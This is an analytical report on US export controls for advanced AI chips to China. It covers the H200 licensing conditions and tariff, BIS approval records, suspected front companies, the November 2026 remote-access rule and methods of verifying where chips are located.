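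In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), he decided this after a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The government's share rose from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the H200, but the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

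### The conditions for a license

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026. An application still faces a presumption of denial unless it meets a list of conditions. If it meets them, officials decide case by case and can refuse.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS presumably chose the limits with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B300, at about 56,000, is far above the TPP limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the A800, the H800 and the H20.

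The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia therefore has a better chance of getting a license to sell H200s to Tencent in Shenzhen than to a Tencent data center in Malaysia.

The exporter must certify that the sale to China will not delay deliveries of any of its advanced chips to American customers or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Critics of the policy doubt that this is possible.

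An independent American laboratory has to test the chips in the United States before they are exported. It may test a sample from each batch, and it must confirm the computing power, memory and connection speeds given in the license application. The laboratory can have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. Its tests would catch a seller who shipped a better chip than the license allowed, but they can't show where the chips go afterwards.

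The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for a military user or purpose, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission from BIS before giving the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not covered by the application. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer and reaches BIS through the exporter, which wants to make the sale. BIS says it will check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate."

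### A cap that grows with American sales

The rule contains no fixed number of chips. For each product, the exporter has to show that:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to users in the United States

Every H200 has the same TPP, so the formula allows Nvidia to ship one to China for every two that American customers have bought. If American customers had bought 1 million H200s by the time Nvidia applied, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. If they bought another 200,000 before its next application, the cap would rise to 600,000.

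The formula caps a chip's total shipments to China at half its total shipments to American customers, with both totals counted from when the product first went on sale. A chip made only for China would therefore have a cap of zero. The H200 had been on the American market since 2024, so its cap was already substantial on the first day. The cap can never fall, and it stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. The formula doesn't spread sales over time, so a seller could in principle use its whole allowance in a few months.

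Each eligible product also has its own cap, and the total for China is the sum of these caps. BIS's stated aim was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The formula easily achieves this for the chips sold under the rule, because Americans can also buy newer chips that China cannot. It does not keep China's absolute computing power below any particular level, so it would guard poorly against the kind of threshold that favors a quantity limit in Weitzman's theory.

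If the cap ever limited sales, it would also change Nvidia's prices in the United States. Every two additional H200s sold there would allow Nvidia to sell one more in China. If each Chinese sale earned $12,000, Nvidia could afford to cut its US price by up to $6,000 per chip to gain those extra sales.

### How a share of sales became an import tariff

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Economists, including Alekseev and Lin, often recommend an export tax for goods with military uses, but the US government cannot impose one, even by an act of Congress. Calling the charge a fee does little to avoid this ban. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the ship used, and a percentage of revenue also depends on the value of the goods rather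 than on services. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids BIS to charge for processing a license application.

The 15% arrangement for the H20 had both problems. It depended on an agreement with the companies, which were unlikely to sue the agency whose licenses they needed.

For the H200, the government taxed imports instead, which the Constitution permits. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and it would normally go to China without passing through the United States. The January rule requires the chips to be tested in the United States and exported from there. When they arrive for testing, the importer pays a 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The chips then leave for China without further charge.

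US customs law often allows refunds of duties on goods that are re-exported, so the tariff raises money only if the importer cannot claim this refund. A court might also decide that a duty on chips imported only to be re-exported is in substance a tax on exports, though a company would probably have to be willing to sue.

### What BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) lists the exact figures, 3,444,160 and 879,868, from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. The approvals covered 21 applications for the H200 and the MI325X.

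The table uses the amounts reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Seller | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | half Nvidia, half AMD | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | half Nvidia, half AMD | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| DiDi | AMD | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | apparently AMD | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |
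| BYD | Nvidia | 4,000 |
| All others | both | about 308,000 |

The approved chips have at least as much total processing performance (TPP) as 950,000 H100s, twice Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2025.

Officials appear to have applied a standard limit, since so many entries are exactly 75,000. If so, the limit did not apply to whole corporate groups, because Tencent and ByteDance each received 75,000 from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD through a subsidiary. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the American limit at 100,000 per company, which does not match the records.

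The requests were for far more chips than the 50% rule was likely to allow. In December 2025, Nvidia asked to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, which would have required it to sell 890,000 in the United States. AMD's licenses for Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi cover 225,000 chips, so AMD could use them in full only if it had shipped at least 450,000 MI325Xs to American users. AMD does not publish its MI325X shipments to American users, but 450,000 would be a very large number for a chip with a small share of the market.

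Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The January rule bars sales to military users as BIS defines them, and companies on the Pentagon's list do not automatically meet that definition. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals call into question whether the Commerce Department had carried out "any serious national security review."

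### Two companies with empty offices

The committee was most concerned about two little-known companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. Its chairman, Brian Mast, called them suspected smuggling fronts and "fake companies." He said it would be of tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale," although The New York Times had already reported that both companies had American approval.

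New Matrix's role was to assemble H200s into servers. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that New York Times journalists visited its registered address in a Beijing industrial park and found an empty building, with wires hanging where the lights should have been, and managers who had no record of the company. New Matrix was about 17 months old. Ownership records connect it to a Chinese investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover for companies linked to the fund. Maginfra shares patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026).

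None of this proves that either company smuggled chips. But a customer check should find things like empty offices and blacklisted affiliates, which the reporters found by visiting an address. An assembler is also riskier than an ordinary buyer because it may handle chips for several customers and could keep some. Shell companies had entered the European gas quota to get free allocations, whereas the suspicion here is that blacklisted companies used unlisted ones to gain access to a legal supply.

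Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Alibaba and a company with an empty office received the same rating, so the ratings don't help officials tell such buyers apart.

Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes." It said its few shipments were legal and authorized by BIS. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in the decisions and that Congress had also received information on denials. The Commerce Department cited the additional security requirements in the January rule.

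The investment analyst Stacy Rasgon thought an approval rate of about one chip in four showed that BIS was not approving everything. That is a fair conclusion about quantity, but a flat limit of 75,000 chips per license would also have cut the total sharply, even if nobody had checked the customers.

Congress learned the details only after BIS had made its decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the administration to notify Congress before it licenses advanced chips for China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities to stop a sale he wanted. The more practical effect would probably be to let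 members ask about a buyer like New Matrix before the chips shipped.

### Approved, shipped and received

The records list the approved licenses as "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few."

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold less than $3.3 billion of licensed chips to China in the first two quarters of shipments. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reports that Nvidia made the first shipments in the quarter that ended on July 26, and that they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data center revenue. Sales in the next quarter were $2.4 billion. At $25,000 per chip, the price CSIS used for an H100, the two-quarter total would be about 130,000 chips at most.

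On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, but China's own limits are the obvious explanation. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in August that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by then, and a few other internet companies later received similar numbers. Chinese officials want to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though its AI companies are short of computing power.

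| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sought by Nvidia and AMD | 3,444,160 | by May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | by May 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia under license | at most about 130,000 | by October 25, 2026 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Received in mainland China | about 40,000 | November 2026 |

The last figure is Grunewald's estimate. The one above it comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and it is hard to reconcile with the others. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have cost $15 billion, over four times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales. They would also be more than 90% of the H200s that BIS could have approved by May, after subtracting AMD's share. Some of the chips may belong to sellers who have not yet recorded a sale, some may have reached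 Hong Kong without a license for China, or the estimate may be too high.

Whatever the size of the stockpile, mainland companies have received less than 5% of the chips that BIS approved. Legal H200s have therefore had little chance to replace smuggled chips. The black-market price of a B300 server more than doubled between June and October 2026, while H200s sat in storage.

### Why the American licenses were worth so little

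The American licenses created almost no quota rent because most of them went unused, just as the AI Diffusion Rule's caps would have created little rent in most countries. Chinese demand for the H200 was high, but Beijing had imposed a much tighter quota of its own at the border. When two governments limit the same trade, the smaller limit sets the quantity. Permission to import was therefore harder to get than an American license, and it held the scarcity value.

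Prices in mainland China show how much that permission might be worth. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), a university tender on October 21 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (roughly $64,000) each, and a dealer's quote for a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year.

### Who received the money

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter. At that margin, a product sold for $25,000 costs about $6,300 to make. The H200 may have a different margin, since licensed sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue. The table combines the reported margin with the $25,000 price and the university's $64,000, on the assumption that Nvidia pays the tariff out of its own revenue.

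| Recipient | Tariff on the full price | Tariff on the manufacturing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and suppliers | $6,300 | $6,300 |
| US Treasury | $6,300 | $1,600 |
| Nvidia | $12,400 | $17,100 |
| Chinese buyer | $39,000 | $39,000 |
| Value of the chip in China | $64,000 | $64,000 |

The Treasury's share depends on the value the importer declares to customs. President Trump spoke of 25% of sales, but a tariff applies to the value of the goods when they enter the country. If Nvidia declared the price its Chinese customers pay, the $2.4 billion of sales would have produced $600 million in tariffs. If it declared what it pays its manufacturers, the amount would have been closer to $150 million, since US customs rules exclude design work done in the United States from the declared value. A charge on revenue, like the one on the H20, would not have depended on the declared value.

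Most of the profit the table shows for Nvidia is the ordinary profit of a company with few competitors, not quota rent. Nvidia would earn that profit on the same chip sold in the United States.

The buyer's gain is the closest thing to a rent and the least certain number in the table. A university that buys two cards from a dealer pays more per chip than a company that orders 10,000 from Nvidia. Nvidia may also have charged its Chinese customers more than $25,000 per chip. In theory, a dominant seller would raise its price until most of the buyers' gain disappeared, but it could not do so for orders agreed before the 2026 price increases. At $40,000 per chip, the gain would shrink to $24,000.

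Even then, the companies that Beijing allowed to import would have gained more per chip than the US Treasury collected. They could benefit without reselling the chips, by using them instead of buying others at the market price. With about 40,000 chips in the mainland, the total gain would be $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and Chinese officials decided which companies received it.

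## Limits on renting chips in foreign data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips that it was barred from buying. It would sign a contract with a cloud company in a country such as Malaysia, upload its data and programs to the data center, and download the results. Small customers usually pay by the hour, while a large AI developer may reserve thousands of chips for several years.

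BIS wrote its export rules for goods that move, but rented chips stay where they are. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations.

A customer that rents chips can run the same calculations as an owner and keep the results. If it trains a model in Malaysia, it can download the weights to Shanghai and keep the model even if it later loses access to the chips. But the provider can cut the customer off at any time. It also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, though it may know little about the purpose if the customer encrypts its data. A chip sold to China keeps working even if Washington later changes its policy, and the seller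 cannot measure how much it is used.

### Megaspeed and Moonshot

The estimates by Grunewald and Epoch AI together imply that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of roughly 440,000 H100s abroad at the end of 2025. The best-documented supplier is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

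The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but this includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer.

Some of Megaspeed's orders closely match the listed Alibaba deals. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with H200s, and one of the Alibaba deals covers 2,248 "computing modules." Speedmatrix also ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million. If each module is a rack of 72 chips, and each chip provides 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits, their combined capacity is 249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops. Another Alibaba deal, worth $1.1 billion, adds exactly 44,820 petaflops. Megaspeed therefore seems to have bought at least some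 of its chips for a specific Chinese customer.

Apex may also have paid for hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about $3.45 million each. Speedmatrix's GB300 modules cost $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. A customer that deposits roughly the price of the equipment and reserves it until March 2028 is in much the same position as an owner, even though a company in Singapore holds the title. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether the companies obtained any US licenses they needed.

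Renting chips to Alibaba was legal, but sending them to China would have been smuggling. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). That alone does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed, and Nvidia says it has located substantially all of the company's chips. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspectors, and it has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). The camouflage that Pitt described makes investigation difficult. A cloud company with large Chinese customers has a lawful reason to buy tens of thousands of chips, and also knows who would pay for smuggled ones.

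The United States has since put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. DayOne Data Centers then ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026). A rental business depends on data center partners as well as chips, so US pressure can disrupt it in ways that would not affect a server already in Shanghai.

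In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Remote use was legal at the time, so any violation would have to be in how Moonshot or its partner acquired the chips. Within days, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, although they had no clear power to stop the rentals.

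### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips in the data center, not the rental contract. It requires a license from anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip knowing that it will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Renting through an intermediary also counts. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so avoiding questions is risky for a seller.

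| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| 2027 chip (CSIS estimate) | 124,000 | 97 |

Three racks of GB300s exceed the threshold, and Speedmatrix's order of 249 racks is about 90 times the threshold. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, fewer than were used to train models like GPT-4. The 200 GB300s would need 19 months for the same work at 16 bits, because their TPP rating is based on their higher speed with 4-bit numbers. Like the country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, a threshold fixed in TPP allows fewer chips with each new generation.

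It is less clear whose computing power counts toward the 12 million threshold. BIS describes access for "an entity," in the singular, while Morrison Foerster describes access for companies. If each customer had its own threshold, one data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 750 H100s each without a license.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and then rents more than 12 million TPP to Tencent, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

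Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions." The threat of losing future chips should deter a growing cloud company much more than one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS may have chosen this penalty because it is less certain of its power over chips that operators bought lawfully before the rule.

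Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a customer sees, do not need a license. BIS considers them less dangerous, but the exemption suits companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which run such systems and also develop large AI models. Because the same chips can do both, a provider would have to know what its customer was running to tell whether the exemption applies, and billing records do not show this.

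The rule separately requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement only if the seller files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the limit on remote access, so an American cloud company still needs a license to send chips to Malaysia for a large Alibaba contract. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

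### Splitting the work below the threshold

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 6,000 H100s, about eight times the threshold.

| Where it rents them | TPP counted together | License needed |
|---|---|---|
| One data center | 95 million | yes |
| Eight linked data centers of one provider | 95 million | yes |
| Eight separate data centers of one provider | 11.9 million each | probably not |
| Eight unrelated providers | 11.9 million each | probably not |

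In the last case, each provider rents out 750 chips and may not know about the other seven. The developer could connect the sites with its own software. The sites might then count as linked, but a provider would need a license only if it knew about the connection, and no provider sees its competitors' customer lists. Identity checks alone would not solve this, because the developer could give all eight providers its real name.

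Splitting a chip rental is harder than registering shell companies to get refrigerant quota, because each piece must be a real data center, and 750 H100s cost almost $19 million at $25,000 each. Splitting is also impractical at a large scale, since a customer that wanted the capacity of Speedmatrix's 249 GB300 racks would need about 90 separate data centers. The threshold seems likely to stop the largest deals, but a determined customer could still assemble several thousand H100s.

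Splitting work across sites hurts some types of computing more than others. Running a finished model is affected least. Each user's request is independent, and 750 H100s can hold many copies of a large model, so the developer can send each request to any free site. Generating artificial training data and testing many small variants of a model are also easy to split.

Training one large model is much harder to split across sites, because the chips have to keep combining their results. For a model with 200 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, each exchange involves about 400 gigabytes. That takes less than half a second over an H100's connection, which carries 900 gigabytes per second, but more than five minutes over an internet line that carries 10 gigabits per second. If the sites had to exchange results after every ten-second training step, they would spend nearly all their time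 waiting.

Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site train its own copy of the model and combining the copies less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the wait in this example adds only about 6% to the training time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each step. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Separate sites can run the practice, but they need regular copies of the updated model.

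The threshold therefore slows the training of large models more than it limits their use. It is better suited to stopping the largest training runs than to holding down China's total computing power.

### Nvidia's quota for its partners

Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a week before the government acted, that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep a 51% non-Chinese share, which in effect caps Chinese business at 49%. If the share refers to chips, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the federal threshold. Nvidia's limit would be stricter than the federal threshold only for partners with fewer than about 1,550 H100s.

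Like the 50% rule for H200 sales, this cap rises with business from other customers. For every 51 chips that a partner rents to non-Chinese customers, it can rent 49 to Chinese ones. If Chinese customers pay more, the partner has a reason to offer everyone else a discount to raise its limit. The total that all partners can rent to Chinese customers has no ceiling.

Nvidia can enforce the quota by refusing to supply a partner, which is quicker than prosecution and does not depend on where the partner is based. But Nvidia earns money from every chip a partner buys to serve Chinese demand, so it has good reason to set a limit that looks responsible to officials and loses it few sales.

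### A ban, a cap and a charge on rented computing

A government that wanted to go beyond a threshold could apply quotas, tariffs or bans to chip-hours, where one chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

Under a ban, providers would have to refuse Chinese-headquartered customers at any volume. They would need to establish who owned every customer, however small the rental, which the 12 million TPP threshold largely spares them from doing. A ban would also end legal rentals and the records they produce. Some demand would move to Huawei chips and to smuggled chips, which no provider can switch off. BIS could come close to a ban under the current rule by refusing every license, but rentals below the threshold would remain legal.

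The main advantage of a cap on chip-hours over a cap on sales is that it limits use directly. Suppose the United States let China buy 50,000 H100s a year. After four years China would have 200,000, which could run for a combined 1.75 billion hours a year. If the United States instead let China rent the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, the limit would stay at 438 million H100-hours a year. Regulators would have to weight the hours by TPP, so that an hour on a GB300 counted as 3.8 hours on an H100.

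Chip-hours are also a closer measure of the computation used in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of rated speed, however many chips share the work. An annual limit below that for each developer would prevent anyone from completing such a run within a year, even by splitting it among eight providers, as long as somebody added up the providers' records. Developers could still spread the run over several years or use very large clusters for short periods, so a government worried about speed would also need to limit the number of chips in use at once.

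As with a cap on sales, the extra profit from limited supply would go to whoever received the allowances. The government would collect it if the allowances were auctioned, but BIS might need new authority to hold an auction because it cannot charge for license applications.

A charge per chip-hour is the hardest control for the United States to apply abroad. The United States taxes H200s bound for China by requiring them to pass through US territory, but computing done in Malaysia for a customer in Shanghai never enters the United States. Malaysia could tax that computing, but it would keep the revenue. The US government could also make payment a condition of a deal with providers, as it did with Nvidia for the H20, though that would raise similar legal doubts.

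By a rough estimate, the charge would have to be more than $5 per chip-hour to make renting as expensive as buying smuggled chips. The $1.1 billion agreement in Megaspeed's records works out to about $3.35 per chip-hour if it covered 17,928 GB300s from March 2026 to March 2028. On China's black market in October, a server with eight of the similar B300s cost about $2.5 million, or around $9 per chip-hour over four years of constant use, before electricity. A 25% charge would add only 84 cents per chip-hour to the rental price, so it would raise money without sending many customers to smugglers or greatly reducing how much they rented.

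### Early effects and objections

The rule affected the market before BIS could have decided many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Some of this may be temporary caution while companies work out what the rule requires. Megaspeed was blacklisted at almost the same time, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

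Chips that operators sell could go to non-Chinese customers, as BIS presumably wants. They could also reach smugglers, since a used server sells for far more in Shenzhen than in Malaysia. In that case, the rule may have replaced a legal rental with a sale that leaves fewer records.

CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026) cites analysts who expect the Megaspeed case to limit Singapore's options and slow business for its companies. Singapore's cooperation matters because providers there hold many of the records that BIS would need. Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since 2025 for suspected breaches of Singaporean law, but AsiaOne reports that the government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

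Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because the chips are not exported. American officials could inspect such a data center more easily than one in Thailand, but the customer in China would get the same computing power.

Other objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS also put the rule into effect without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to be the threshold and the method of adding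 up linked sites. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals could be challenged, which matters to operators that relied on the 2009 advice.

It is unclear whether BIS can regulate a cloud service under a law written for exports. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly give it that power. Stanciuc reported in August that the House had passed bipartisan legislation to do this but the Senate had not, and expected Nvidia and other companies to fight any limit on overseas access. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed the act among the laws "on the way." If it passes, BIS could require a license for the rental without having to treat a new customer as a transfer of chips.

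## What each instrument needs to be enforced

Even if Congress gives BIS clear authority over rented chips, enforcing the rules will still require finding out who is renting them. Enforcing bans, caps and tariffs on chip sales requires other kinds of information, some of it in shipping records and some held only by foreign companies.

### What someone has to observe

A ban needs the least bookkeeping. A B300 in China is evidence of a violation, no matter who owns it or how many others are there. But American officials cannot search Chinese data centers, and satellites help only a little. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Satellite images also don't show whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei. In practice, officials have to enforce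 the ban in third countries, by checking that chips sold there legally have not left. A server missing from a Malaysian data center is weaker evidence of a violation than a server found in Shenzhen, because the owner may have had a lawful reason to move it.

A cap needs a running count. If it covers only sales, like the 50% rule for the H200, the exporter's own shipping records are nearly enough. If it limits what a country or company may hold, the count has to follow every chip:

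chips held now = chips held before + purchases + transfers in − transfers out − retirements

Export records show purchases, but they show retirements and resales between foreign companies only if the owners report them. Retirements matter because each one makes room for a new chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study in which a US supercomputing center physically replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, a country with 50,000 chips would lose about 225 a year to hardware failure, so a report of several thousand broken chips would justify an inspection.

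A tariff needs a point at which somebody has to pay and an accurate value to apply the rate to. The United States created the payment point by sending H200s through American laboratories, but the revenue still depends on the price the importer declares. A charge on total processing performance (TPP) would remove that problem. At 40 cents per unit of TPP, the importer would owe about $6,300 for each H200, whatever the invoice showed. After payment, the government needs to track the chip only if some buyers remain banned, but it still has to find chips that never passed the payment point.

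Enforcing a limit on cloud use requires knowing each customer's real identity and how much that customer rents from all providers combined. Each provider knows only about its own rentals, and nobody has the total.

### Ways of checking, compared

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. The table gives their effectiveness ratings for seven of them.

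| Method | In use already? | Effectiveness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the data center | yes | high | inspectors' time and travel |
| Random request to return a chip | no | high | storage and trained staff at embassies |
| Location check by signal delay | no | high | a network of servers |
| Live video inspection | in similar forms | medium | cameras and auditors' time |
| Thorough customer identity check | yes | medium | exporters' compliance staff |
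| Audit of cloud use | no | medium | access to providers' records |
| Check of export documents | in similar forms | low | auditors' time |

A "high" rating means that even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. The rating for data center visits seems too high, given what happened in the Super Micro case.

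### Inspections and registries

An inspector who visits a data center compares the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the numbers on record. The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that n randomly chosen serial numbers include at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An inspector who checks 29 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if a tenth of the chips are missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check 299 for the same chance.

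This calculation assumes that the equipment is genuine. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work. An inspector can get stronger proof by having a running chip identify itself with the cryptographic key its manufacturer built into it.

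Inspectors also learn little about undeclared sites by visiting declared ones. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, which is partly why it failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

An inspector checking the serial numbers of chips needs a list to compare them with. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has license applications and export filings, but these record what companies shipped, not what is in a building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require chip owners to keep inventory logs. Only data centers in its program for preapproved buyers have to keep them, and they report twice a year.

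A registry of serial numbers, owners and locations would fill this gap. Like the EU's refrigerant portal, it would be useful only if officials at the border and in the field could consult it. Registering new chips at the factory would be easiest, because TSMC makes nearly all of them, while chips already sold would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's chips to particular buildings, though it was looking for just the largest data centers.

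A registry shows where a chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. BIS could pick a serial number and ask the owner to deliver that chip to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, instead of sending an inspector. The deadline is short so that a chip in another country would probably arrive late. Data centers already swap out broken chips, so giving one up for a few days shouldn't disrupt them much, and BIS could lend a replacement. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

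### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check starts with a trusted server at a known address. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each kilometer between server and chip adds 10 microseconds to the round trip. The chip can therefore be no farther away than:

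distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

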